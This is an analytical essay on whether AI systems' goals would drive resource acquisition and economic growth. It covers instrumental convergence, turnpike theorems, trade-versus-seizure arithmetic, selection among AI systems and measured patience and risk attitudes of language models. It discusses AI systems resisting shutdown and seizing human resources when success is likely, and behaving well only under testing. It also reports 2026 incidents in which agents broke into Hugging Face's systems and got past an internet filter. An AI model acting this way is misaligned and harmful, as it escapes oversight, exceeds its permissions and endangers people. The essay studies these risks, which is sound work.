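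This example supports the claim about resources but not the claim about growth. The universe starts with 30 usable bits and ends with 19, so the agent uses up a stock without adding to it. An agent would expand production only if the world contained something like the solar panels and the agent was willing to wait for the gains. In the model, the agent is always willing to wait, because its score depends only on the final state.

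Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already accepts the argument. They also assume an agent that finds the best possible plan, and they acknowledge that their model cannot show when a less capable system would start behaving this way.

### Counting the goals that favour more options

Alexander Turner and four co-authors took another approach in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out their definition of power, which measures how well an agent could do from a given situation, averaged over the goals it might have:

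power = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of (best achievable value − reward for the present state)

Here γ (gamma) is the weight the agent gives a reward one step later, compared with the same reward now. The fraction containing γ keeps the result finite for very patient agents.

Turner and his co-authors prove that, under most ways of assigning rewards, situations with more options give an agent at least as much power as those with fewer. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down or go through a door to nine other states, and can stay in any of the ten forever. If we randomly assign ten different rewards to these states, the highest is behind the door nine times out of ten, so most assignments give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

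They conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Keeping options open often favours growth, because a machine that can make many things leaves more options than a finished product such as a paperclip. But it can also favour restraint, because burning oil to expand production rules out its other possible uses.

### Objections from Thorstad and Gallow

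Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse. Power may be useful for many goals, many agents may pursue it, and they may pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money, for example, is useful to him, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He argues that the formal results don't establish the third claim, which arguments about catastrophe depend on.

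Growth requires much less of AI systems than catastrophe does, because an economy can grow when everyone works for pay and nobody steals. AI systems could therefore favour growth even if Thorstad is right that they would not seize power, provided they wanted additional resources enough to invest.

Thorstad's objection to counting goals matters more for growth. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with 20 harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting different kinds of sheep. If rewards are shuffled among the resulting 29 states, the best state is harmless in 20 out of 29 shufflings. Either designers can prevent the danger very easily, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Thorstad also points out that designers do not choose goals by shuffling rewards. A person who values helping an old lady across the street could not easily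 have had the opposite values, however many harmful alternatives one can list.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) applies a similar criticism to the model of regions. Designers could give the people's region a high value, and the agent would then bring resources into it from elsewhere. Growth could still follow, but it would serve people.

Whether designers can do this reliably is a separate question. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a good answer in conversation is only weak evidence of how a system would act if it controlled a large part of the economy.

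Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be valuable to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him reach his goals, but he doesn't think the money is worth the time it would take to earn. Similarly, an AI system whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail at that goal if it first developed advanced technology.

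Gallow asks what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were random. In a single choice between two actions, each is equally likely to be the better one. When there are more options or a series of choices, he finds that the agent tends to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more choices available later. These tendencies can be slight. In one illustration with three options, the agent chooses the least uncertain about 38% of the time and the most uncertain about 29%. He finds no general tendency to acquire resources.

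This result depends on what "random" means. Gallow assumes that how much an agent likes one possible world is unrelated to how much it likes any other. An agent that loves a world with 100 paperclips might therefore hate an otherwise identical world with 101. Very few such agents would consistently want more of anything. In practice, developers train systems to earn more money or solve more problems, and additional resources usually help with goals of that kind.

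When critics objected to his assumption, Gallow replied that it was the most natural one he could find and asked which alternative they would use. The exchange suggests that the case for convergence depends on what kinds of goals AI systems acquire, not just on their intelligence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, likewise finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but warns that the claim may have limited use for prediction.

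### Why different goals can lead to the same growth path

An older result in economics is that planners with different goals behave alike most of the time. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow described it in 1958 by comparing growth to a long car journey. Drivers with different destinations all take the same fast road, or turnpike, and leave it only near the end. Roy Radner proved a version in 1961 for planners who care only about what they hold on a final date.

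The turnpike is the mix of goods that can grow fastest in von Neumann's expanding economy. Under the turnpike theorem, a planner with a long horizon stays close to this mix for all but a limited number of periods, and that number does not increase with the length of the plan.

In the earlier economy of chips and energy, making either good takes twice as much of the other good as of itself, and growth is fastest with equal amounts of both. Suppose one AI system's goal is to have as many chips as possible on the final date, and another's is to have as much energy as possible on that date. The table shows how much energy each system should hold for every 100 units of chips.

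| Periods before the final date | If the goal is chips | If the goal is energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 50 |
| 2 | 80 | 125 |
| 3 | 108 | 93 |
| 4 | 98 | 103 |
| 5 | 101 | 99 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |

In a plan lasting 50 periods, the two systems would run almost identical economies for the first 45.

The resemblance to instrumental convergence is an interpretation, since the theorem is about planners in general, not AI specifically. If the comparison holds, it makes the convergence argument more specific, because AIs with different goals would then seek not only to acquire resources but to expand productive capacity as fast as possible.

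The conditions are demanding. The planner must keep control until the end, want something the economy can make more of, and want nothing from the economy before then. If the planner also wants to consume along the way, the economy grows more slowly, as it does under human owners.

### How long it pays to wait

Suppose an AI system controls capital that grows by 10% a year, and it can turn all of this capital into paperclips whenever it likes. If it waits 50 years, it can make about 117 times as many. But each year it might lose control, for instance because people shut it down or a rival takes its capital. If it values every paperclip equally, the number it can expect is

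paperclips from converting now × (1.10 × (1 − yearly risk))^years

| Yearly risk of losing control | Chance of keeping control for 50 years | Expected paperclips, compared with converting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 117 times |
| 5% | 7.7% | 9 times |
| 9.1% | 0.9% | the same |
| 12% | 0.2% | 0.2 times |

At a risk of 12%, the system does about five times better by making its paperclips immediately. An insecure AI system may therefore contribute nothing to growth even if its goal has no upper limit.

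Discounting also makes waiting less attractive. At a risk of 5%, the system should wait only if it discounts future paperclips by less than 4.5% a year. Satiation has a similar effect. If four times as many paperclips are worth only twice as much to the system, it should wait only if the risk is below 4.7%.

The system could also spend resources to reduce the risk. If better security lowered growth from 10% to 8% but cut the risk from 12% to 2%, waiting would become worthwhile again. So the danger that discourages investment can also lead a system to build defences or remove the people who threaten it.

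A system could also lose control of the outcome if its goal changes. Bostrom argues that agents have a reason to prevent this, since a future self with different goals would not finish the present plan. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. If goals drift, an agent is less likely to complete a plan that takes 50 years to produce results.

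### Four goals compared

#### Unlimited paperclips

The goal of making as many paperclips as possible gives the strongest reason to grow, but also leads to a paradox. If growth never slowed and the system faced no risk and did not discount the future, it would always do better by waiting another year, so it would never make a paperclip. An end date or physical limits would resolve this. For example, even an economy spreading through space at the speed of light would be growing by only about 1% a year after 300 years, so a system with a 1% yearly risk of losing control would start converting its resources into paperclips then.

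Bostrom points out that even a system that discounts the future may keep expanding as growth slows. The benefit of sending out another self-copying spacecraft in the distant future is worth little today, but so are the resources it would use then. The decision depends mainly on how soon the system would recover the resources used to build each spacecraft.

#### A thousand paperclips

A system whose goal is to make a thousand paperclips gains nothing by waiting if it can already make them all. If it can make only ten, the decision depends on whether partial success counts. At a 12% yearly risk of losing control, a system that values each paperclip up to the thousandth would convert its capital into paperclips immediately. One that values only the complete thousand would wait 49 years for its capital to grow enough, even though its chance of keeping control that long is just 0.2%.

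Bostrom adds that even a system that wants only 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check its work. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it has miscounted, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If a check is worth the time and resources only when it adds more than 0.01 points, the system stops after two. It would continue indefinitely only if checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do.

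#### One button kept pressed

Keeping a button pressed takes few resources at any moment, but the goal may never end. If an AI system has a 1% yearly risk of failing, it can expect to keep the button pressed for 100 years. Reducing the risk to 0.1% extends this to 1,000 years, so a system that values future years as much as the present one might build ever stronger defences.

If the system discounts at 5% a year, the same improvement in security is worth much less. The present value of its success rises from the equivalent of 16.7 years to 19.6, and perfect security would raise it only to 20. Such a system would stop investing in defence once further protection became expensive.

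#### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite Marvin Minsky's speculation that an AI system trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. Whether that would help depends on how long the proof would take with existing computers.

Suppose an AI system wants to find a proof as soon as possible. It has one computer, which would need 1,000 years for the search, and it can increase its number of computers by 10% a year. It should build computers for about 48 years and then search for about ten. Another year of building saves time only if the search would take more than 11 years with the computers it already has, so the system would build none for a proof that needed only five years of computing. But it cannot know in advance how much computing it will need. If no proof exists, it could go on searching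 and seeking more computers forever.

### Growth that ends when the goal is carried out

The system searching for a proof stops expanding its computers after 48 years, even though it could continue. In general, growth that serves a final goal lasts only until it is time to use the accumulated resources. If an AI system controlled most of the economy, its orders for new machines would fall to zero at that point. The companies that made them would lose their main customer, and output would collapse unless people or other AI systems bought something else.

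How much this would harm people depends on what the AI system left behind. A system that stopped after completing a proof would leave the computers intact, so people might be able to use them. A system whose goal was to make paperclips could dismantle the power stations for their metal.

Decades of fast growth would not show that an AI system's final goal was harmless. In the economy of chips and energy, a system whose final goal is chips behaves almost like one whose final goal is energy until a few periods before the end. Owners who planned to share the output among people could follow the same path.

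### When trade pays better than seizure

An AI system can get more resources by buying them from people or by taking them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent with no concern for people would trade only while trade yields more than force would. Other writers had argued that trade and cooperation are also convergent goals, so powerful systems would behave ethically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is reasonable only if machines are not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

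A simple example shows what the choice depends on. An AI system has an income of 20 units a year and gains another 3 by trading with people. If it seized their capital, it would gain 10 a year instead, but if the attempt failed it would lose everything. Seizure has the higher expected income if its chance of success exceeds

(own income + gain from trade) ÷ (own income + income from seized capital) = 23 ÷ 30 = 77%

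The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Without people's knowledge, the capital yields only 5 a year | 92% |
| Trade is worth 8 a year | 93% |
| The AI system's own income is 200 a year | 97% |
| People have a 30% chance of shutting the system down if it doesn't act | 54% |

People are safer when they know how to do things the system can't, and when attacking them is likely to fail. The threat of shutdown makes seizure more attractive if success would remove that threat. Great wealth is not a reliable safeguard. A very rich system appears cautious in the table because it has more to lose, but it would probably also be more likely to win and could survive a failure.

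Because machines and people compete for land and energy, the benefits of trade also have to exceed what the system could gain by using people's share itself.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an AI system could take the Earth's resources as well as the far larger resources of space. They are replying to writers who think AI would leave people alone because space contains so much more. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and living things store about ten times that amount per square metre on average. An indifferent system would leave this energy alone only if collecting it took more resources than it provided.

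The system's goals also affect the choice. A system that could do everything it wanted with an income of 20 would gain nothing from seizure, whatever its odds of success. Thorstad suggests making systems risk-averse or limiting how much they can value any outcome, either of which can make such a gamble less attractive. Bostrom notes that a system might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify this, so that it could make deals nobody would otherwise trust it to honour.

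Without such a commitment, cooperation could end suddenly. In the starting case, a system would trade with people if an attack had a 60% chance of success, but would attack them if the chance rose to 80%. Its goal would not have to change, so years of peaceful trade would be weak evidence of how it would behave after becoming more powerful. People would have to keep the chance of a successful seizure low, for example by limiting how much of the power supply, weapons and communications any one system controls.

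## How firms and competition shape AI goals

An AI system could pursue growth even if its final goal didn't require it. A company might train the system to make money and reward it for expanding the business. Or many systems might compete, and those that gathered and reinvested resources might become the most common, whatever goals the others had.

### Would AI inherit the economy's goals?

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that AI can't be aligned with human values while the economy that produces it is not. Their argument is roughly:

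1. Today's economy pursues growth rather than human wellbeing within environmental limits.
2. Companies develop AI to compete and make profits in this economy.
3. AI systems will therefore learn to pursue growth.
4. A very capable system that pursued growth without limit could treat people as resources to use up.
5. Making AI safe therefore requires changing the goals of the economy as well as the technology.

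Research cited for the first premise finds that humanity has crossed seven of nine "planetary boundaries", the limits of environmental conditions that are safe for people, while billions still can't meet their essential needs. Few would dispute the second premise.

The third premise is the weakest. O'Neill and colleagues write that developing advanced AI in a growth-oriented economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth, but they give no example of a system that acquired this goal. Developers reward a model when its program runs or its answer is correct, not when it raises GDP. A profit-seeking hospital chain can train a model that only looks for tumours, while a charity could accidentally train one that maximises the number of food parcels sent.

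The premise becomes more plausible as companies give AI broader tasks. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects companies to move from instructions such as "make this layout more efficient" to ones such as "find new ways to make money", and to give AI systems access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. If developers rewarded a system for a company's revenue over long periods, it might well learn to seek revenue for its own sake.

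O'Neill and colleagues also compared 417 occupations to see whether AI threatens work that people value. Using estimates from 2013, they found that the jobs easiest to automate were the less satisfying and meaningful ones, and ease of automation accounted for 27% of the differences between occupations. With estimates from 2023, it accounted for only 1%. This suggests AI could now take over many jobs people like. But the estimates describe what AI could do, not what companies choose to automate, so they are not evidence that the profit motive is to blame.

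### Pueyo's economy of growing firms

Pueyo made an earlier version of the argument in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*. It doesn't depend on what AI systems learn in training. Pueyo assumes that engineers have solved the technical problem of alignment, that AI does exactly what markets reward, and that governments barely interfere. For all firms together,

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes

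Firms expand mainly by reinvesting retained earnings, so those that keep more should outgrow the others. Pueyo expects AI to replace senior managers, wages to fall to what workers need to survive, and payments to owners to disappear.

For example, two firms each have equipment worth 300 and produce 100 a year. Each spends 60 on wages, 15 on replacing worn equipment and 5 on taxes. One pays its owners 15 and retains 5, so it grows by 1.7% a year. The other has no owners to pay, so it retains 20 and grows by 6.7%. After 50 years it is 11 times as large as its rival.

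In practice, the first firm could sell new shares to investors who expected dividends, but the second could not. Foundations without shareholders have existed for centuries and have not taken over most industries, so outside investment may matter more than Pueyo assumes. Pueyo also acknowledges that if each firm maximised its own growth, the whole economy would not necessarily grow as fast as possible.

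The example also raises a problem for one remedy that O'Neill and colleagues suggest, turning the leading AI companies into non-profits. Because it has no owners to pay, a non-profit could grow faster than any other firm. The change would help only if the organisation had a social purpose that someone could enforce, which is presumably why they also call for collective ownership.

### Enough instead of the most

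O'Neill and colleagues want AI systems to satisfice, which means aiming for enough of several things rather than the most of one. Plentiful health care can't make up for a lack of food, so a satisficing system has to meet a separate threshold for each need. The thresholds come from the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", which sets a minimum for each human need and a maximum for each kind of environmental pressure.

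If an economy has 100 units of energy and meeting everyone's needs takes 60, a satisficing system could use 60, while a system that maximised output would use all 100. If better technology then halved the energy needed to make each good, the satisficing system would need only 30. The maximising system would still use 100 and make twice as many goods.

This is an extreme case of the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads people to consume more, which cancels some or all of the savings. To prevent it, O'Neill and colleagues propose caps on energy and material use, including limits on data centres' energy use or on computing itself. They also suggest taxing environmental damage, which would discourage resource use without capping the total.

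Their data give a rough idea of how much a cap on data centres' energy use would slow AI. The computing power of all installed Nvidia chips doubled every 9.8 months between 2019 and 2024, while the energy efficiency of leading AI hardware doubled only every 22.7 months. If energy use were capped at today's level, data centres' computing power could grow only as fast as chips became more efficient. At these rates, it would rise about sixfold in five years instead of 70-fold.

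Such a cap would have drawbacks. If medical research depended on computing power that the cap ruled out, patients would wait longer for new treatments. Companies might also move their data centres to countries without a cap. And a cap would not change an AI system's goals. Once total energy use was fixed, a system that still pursued growth could get more energy only by taking it from other users, so someone would have to protect each user's share.

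Satisficing would not guarantee safety either. A system told to make a thousand paperclips might keep gathering resources because it was never certain it had made enough, and a system told to meet the Doughnut's thresholds might do the same. Most of those thresholds would also be easier to meet with fewer people, so designers would have to explicitly rule out reducing the population. O'Neill and colleagues find it harder to imagine a disaster if AI were told to bring everyone into the Doughnut than if it were told to maximise GDP. That is reasonable, because the Doughnut's environmental maximums would limit how much a system could take. They also recommend AI tools that people use for specific problems over agents that make decisions for them.

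### The case for letting AI and markets grow

Effective accelerationists, whose movement has become popular in Silicon Valley, argue that everything good comes from growth and that human wants are infinite, so no amount of growth is enough. They consider free markets the most effective way to organise a technological society, because central planners could never make all the necessary calculations. They also want a feedback loop in which more energy runs more AI and better AI finds more energy. On this view, AI that gets its goals from the market has the right goals, and a cap on growth would harm everyone who would have benefited from the inventions it prevented.

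This view has some historical support. Over two centuries of growth, the share of the world's children who die before age five fell from roughly four in ten to about one in 25. Growth paid for much of the food, clean water and medicine that made this possible, although medical knowledge also helped countries that stayed poor.

Critics of growth reply that rich countries no longer need more of it. In *A response to Daniel Susskind*, Parrique (2025) defends degrowth, a planned and democratic reduction of production and consumption in rich countries, which he distinguishes from a recession. He accuses Susskind, an economist who favours growth, of relying on a single figure from a blog to show that output can rise while environmental damage falls. He also considers Susskind's evidence on income and happiness outdated. Better data could settle both points, but would not show what goals an AI system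 would learn.

Profit also gives companies a reason to build AI that does what customers ask. If an accounting system spent a client's money on extra servers, the client would soon cancel the contract. This incentive works best when customers can check the result and switch to a competitor. Hendrycks warns that people may reward a model for telling them what they want to hear, so a system that only appears useful can sell well. O'Neill and colleagues add that advertising shapes what customers ask for.

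The accelerationist case also assumes that the customers are people, which would not be true in a machine-only economy.

O'Neill and colleagues also question the claim that planning is impossible, because advanced AI might be able to do the calculations. They imagine AI systems proposing ways to meet people's needs and citizens choosing between the proposals by direct vote. Whoever controlled the systems that drew them up would have a great deal of influence.

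### Selection among AI systems

Even if most developers avoided growth-seeking goals, competition might favour the systems that had them. Hendrycks argues that natural selection will act on AI because it needs only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

- **Variation:** AI systems differ, for instance because companies adapt them to different jobs.
- **Retention:** New versions resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse code, data and designs.
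- **Differential fitness:** Some kinds of system spread faster than others.

Hendrycks expects weaker constraints to help an AI system spread. A system that must never break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid getting caught. A company is also less likely to switch off a system that runs its daily operations than one it can easily do without. He calls systems "selfish" if they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

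Suppose 99 out of 100 AI systems never seek more computing power, and developers replace each of them with one new version a year. The remaining system earns enough money to replace itself with two new versions a year, which do the same. After seven years, the expanding systems are the majority. The table shows their long-run share if some new versions don't inherit the tendency to expand, or if authorities shut some of the expanding systems down.

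| New versions that inherit the habit | Expanding systems shut down each year | Long-run share of expanding systems |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 30% | 65% |
| 90% | 50% | 0% |

The authorities have to shut down expanding systems about as fast as they multiply, but they don't have to catch every one. Hendrycks himself notes that global coordination could thwart natural selection, though only on an unprecedented scale.

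One objection is that people choose which AI systems to copy, much as breeders chose the gentler descendants of wolves. But people can choose only by what they observe. Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could behave well only when someone is checking, as Volkswagen cars limited their emissions only during tests. He also notes that developers have already traded transparency for performance by moving from programs with rules that people could inspect to models that even their creators don't fully understand. This trade is evidence that competition can weaken safety, but not that it produces systems that seek resources.

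A system can also spread without gathering resources, as a navigation app may run on a billion phones without owning anything. Competition favours resource-seeking only if the resources help a system to spread. At present, an AI system's earnings go to a company, so selection for resource-seeking would act on companies first, as in Pueyo's argument.

### Hanson's race into space

Competition would be hardest to restrain across interstellar distances. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who spread from star to star by sending out "seeds", spacecraft that can each start a new colony. The colonists can keep advancing if

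seeds launched per colony ÷ launches needed for one seed to survive ≥ 1

Among the colonists who meet this condition, those who travel the greatest distance per year come to dominate the frontier.

A group that spent even a little on luxury would lose its place among the fastest colonists. Suppose the fastest colonists start a new generation every 500 years, and a colony's resources are growing by 1% a year when it launches its seeds. A group that sets aside 10% of its resources for enjoyment has to wait about 11 years longer each generation to launch the same number of seeds. After half a million years, it is 21 generations behind.

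In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) expects life at the frontier to be hard, even with the best possible technology, provided that colonists differ from one another, pass on their traits and compete for many generations. A strong central government could prevent this competition by making all colonists behave alike, but only if it acted early. While the home economy was still growing fast, the government could send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who broke the rules. Later, the fastest colonists would be too far away to control. In a mailing-list discussion, Hanson (2003) argued that nobody could take over evolution in the long run without unified control of the universe.

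*Space races* notes that Hanson's result depends on colonists making short journeys, which leads to many generations. If spacecraft could settle distant places directly, there would be fewer generations, and colonists might follow different strategies. Hanson himself gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years.

Even if he is right, expansion would dominate only near the frontier. In the 2008 version, established colonies are easy to defend, so settlers who stay behind can keep goals unrelated to growth. The fastest AI systems at the frontier would not need to have growth as an ultimate goal either. Like the earlier systems whose goals were chips or energy, they could expand first and pursue their goals later.

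### A company whose agents have to stop

Suppose a company uses AI agents to translate legal archives. Each job has a fixed budget of $100, and the law requires the agents to stop when the translation is complete.

The profit motive does not make these agents seek growth. If clients pay a fixed price, the company keeps whatever the agents don't spend, so it has a reason to train them to finish cheaply. The rules also make the agents satisfice by setting a threshold for success and a cap on resources. But the cap applies to each job, not to the company's total spending. If the cost of a job falls from $100 to $50 and orders triple, total spending rises by half. Output can therefore grow even if no agent seeks growth.

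Suppose a foreign competitor ignores the law. Its agents never stop looking for work, and they use their earnings to run more agents, so their number grows by 20% a year. If both companies start with the same number and the law-abiding one never expands, the competitor has 86% of all the agents after ten years. If the law-abiding company's managers reinvest its profits and expand by 15% a year, the competitor has only about 60%. The duty to stop is therefore much easier to sustain if people manage the expansion. It is also much easier to sustain if the government bars clients from using agents that don't comply.

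Selection could also happen inside the company. If it billed by the hour, agents that were slow to call a job complete would earn more on it, and engineers might copy their settings without noticing why they earned more. The fixed budget would limit this, because auditors can check spending much more easily than they can judge whether a translation is finished. The company could let the client decide when the work is finished, since the client pays for any extra work. But a client that had come to rely on the agents might want to keep them, so the duty to stop would have to apply to clients as well.

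## Unpredictable AI goals as a source of economic uncertainty

A manager can write a rule that AI agents must stop when a job is complete and still not know what they will do in situations the rule doesn't cover. Economists forecasting the effects of AI have the same problem on a larger scale. They are unsure what AI systems will be able to do and what goals those systems will pursue.

Uncertainty about goals matters even when everyone agrees on what AI systems can do. In the machine economy described earlier, identical machines produced annual growth ranging from −5% to 19%, depending on how patient their owners were and how quickly the owners' wants faded. Goals are also harder to measure than capabilities. A tester can check a capability by setting a task, but has to infer a goal from the system's choices, and the system may choose differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

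An AI system's goals matter more as its abilities grow. A system that controls 1% of output can do only limited good or harm, whatever its goals. Jones (2023) points out in *The A.I. Dilemma* that the AI most likely to raise living standards greatly is also the most likely to threaten human survival. O'Neill and colleagues plot five paths for world GDP per person to 2050, each based on a different study. They attribute the wide spread largely to disagreement about whether AI will match human abilities. But the highest path and the one that ends in human extinction both assume AI that far surpasses people, and they differ mainly in what the AI does with its abilities.

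### Three grounds for predicting AI goals

Bostrom gives three reasons to think that people could predict the goals of a very capable AI system.

**Design.** If developers can reliably give a system the goal they intend, others can predict its behaviour from what the developers want. It is unclear whether developers can do this. They train today's models by rewarding good outputs, and a model can earn those rewards while learning a goal the developers didn't intend, as the bakery system did when it learned to maximise loaves. An outsider would also need to know who will build the system and what they want.

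A digital copy of a person's brain might inherit that person's motives, though Bostrom warns that copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Language models have a looser link to human motives, since they learn from text that people wrote. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) describes a model that answered a standard test of impatience much as an impatient person would. When asked why, the model replied that it had no preferences and had estimated how people usually choose. Such explanations may be inaccurate, but the example shows why human-like answers are weak evidence of human-like goals.

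If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, observers can predict how a system will pursue its goal without knowing what the goal is. Bostrom expects such predictions to be more reliable for more intelligent systems. But the thesis is little help in predicting how long a system will keep accumulating resources or what it will eventually do with them.

These grounds leave out details that a growth model needs: a discount rate, a measure of how quickly wants fade and, for uncertain investments, an attitude to risk. Researchers have begun to measure some of these in language models.

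### How patient language models are

*EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum one month to five years later. It then calculated the yearly interest rate that best explained each model's choices. A single rate fitted the choices of every model well except Gemini 1.5 Pro, and tended to fit newer models better.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models $1,000 now or up to 30 times as much after as long as five years. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do:

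value today = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay)

Here k measures impatience. On this curve, an extra month matters less the longer the wait already is. The hyperbolic fit improved as models got larger, although the analysis excluded models whose choices were too inconsistent to produce a curve.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports hyperbolic discount rates (k) below 0.005 for language models, compared with about 0.013 for people. If the delay is measured in days, $100 due in 100 days is worth about $43 today to the typical person and at least $67 to the models.

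The numbers are unsuitable for a growth model, even though that comparison makes the models look patient. At a k of 0.005, the agent would value $100 due in a year at only $35 today, so it would demand a return of about 180% to wait. An owner that impatient would let every machine in the earlier example wear out. People who give such answers in experiments still save for retirement, and *Why wait?* (2026) notes that measured discount rates poorly predict behaviour outside the laboratory.

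Measurements of a model's patience also vary with the test. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step made a small one less patient and a larger one more patient. They also gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the earlier payment could meet. The small model they studied most closely chose the later payment about half the time, even though it would arrive too late, and its choice depended largely on which option was presented first. Some leading commercial models chose the earlier payment at least 95% of the time. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most of the models tested did not choose to wait steadily more often as the reward for waiting grew. *EconEvals* may have found better results because it tested larger commercial models.

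Training could also make AI impatient in another way. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results, developers usually discount rewards by a fixed factor for each step of delay. If the factor is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of an immediate one. Those steps might take two minutes or three months, so the factor alone does not give a yearly discount rate. *Why wait?* describes the factor as mostly a computational convenience and reports that agents can perform much better on complex tasks when developers reduce discounting. Companies that want agents to finish long projects therefore have a reason to train them to be more patient.

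### How language models treat risk

An owner's attitude to risk affects which factories and research projects get money. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their average return and how widely the return varies. They summarised the choices with the formula

score = average return − b × (variability² + average return²)

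where a higher b means more aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, but b ranged from 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose one investment returns 5% on average with a variability of 10%, and another returns 10% with a variability of 30%. A model at the low end would pick the riskier investment and a model at the high end the safer one. If millions of investors delegated their decisions to AI, the choice of supplier could therefore affect which businesses got funding.

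The models consistently ranked clearly better investments above worse ones, but the strength of their preferences depended on irrelevant details, such as an extra option that nobody should choose. Both Llama models in Buchanan and Foster's test avoided risk, whereas the earlier *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) reported a strong tendency to take risks in Llama and OLMo models. The two papers tested different Llama versions on different tasks, so neither result describes a fixed trait of Llama models.

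Newer models seem to be moving towards risk neutrality, which means choosing the option with the highest average payoff. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models either a 50% chance of 20 tokens or a smaller guaranteed number. A risk-neutral chooser would switch to the guarantee at about 9.5 tokens on their scale. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 switched at 7.6, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5. Answers also became less sensitive to wording. They suggest that both changes have the same cause, since a model that calculates the average payoff gets the same answer however the tester phrases the question. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) likewise found that choices mostly followed average payoffs, although most models preferred the sure option when the averages were equal.

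Higher stakes made the leading models more cautious. The table shows roughly how much of the average payoff each model would give up for certainty.

| Model | Average payoff of $10 | Average payoff of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | near 0% | near 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

A company that tested Claude Opus 5 with small sums would therefore misjudge how it would handle a large fund. The paper's figures also show that Opus 5 gave much less stable answers than the other leading models, although the paper's text describes it as more stable. Its switching point moved up or down by as much as 1.5 tokens depending on whether the choices were presented together or separately.

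Developers can partly control these attitudes. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to closely match a chosen level of risk aversion, and most models in *EconEvals* followed a stated interest rate at least 90% of the time. For simple, well-defined choices, these results support Bostrom's first ground. But the tests involve hypothetical money, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that lottery choices may not predict what agents do in realistic situations, such as whether they break safety rules. Researchers also cannot use lotteries to detect a goal that a system would pursue only if it had much more power.

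### Why past growth may give no warning

Past growth helps predict future growth if the causes stay the same. But an AI system's goals might make little difference to the economy until the system is powerful enough to act on them against opposition. In *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"*, a 2021 debate with fellow AI researcher Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that regulation and slow adoption could keep AI from changing much of the economy before it became dangerous. In this scenario, GDP would grow normally until a misaligned system killed everyone.

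On this view, a good economic record cannot rule out the danger. Suppose an observer thinks AI is equally likely to have safe or dangerous goals. If a dangerous system would behave well until it could win, five good years are just as likely in either case, and the observer should still put the danger at 50%. But if a dangerous system would cause a visible failure in 30% of years, and a safe one never would, the chance of a dangerous system going five years without one is only 17%, and the observer should lower the estimate to 14%.

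Christiano expected much more warning. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable system, others will build slightly weaker ones that are already very useful. He predicted that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, which would be obvious. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, giving institutions time to find and correct failures, as they have with earlier technologies.

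An incident in July 2026 partly supports this more hopeful view. During a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage of it, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. The failure was visible within days and led OpenAI to pause some training. That correction did not prevent another failure in September, when an OpenAI agent got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet. People noticed both failures, but neither shows whether a more capable system would also reveal its goals before it could do irreversible harm.

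### How much risk faster growth is worth

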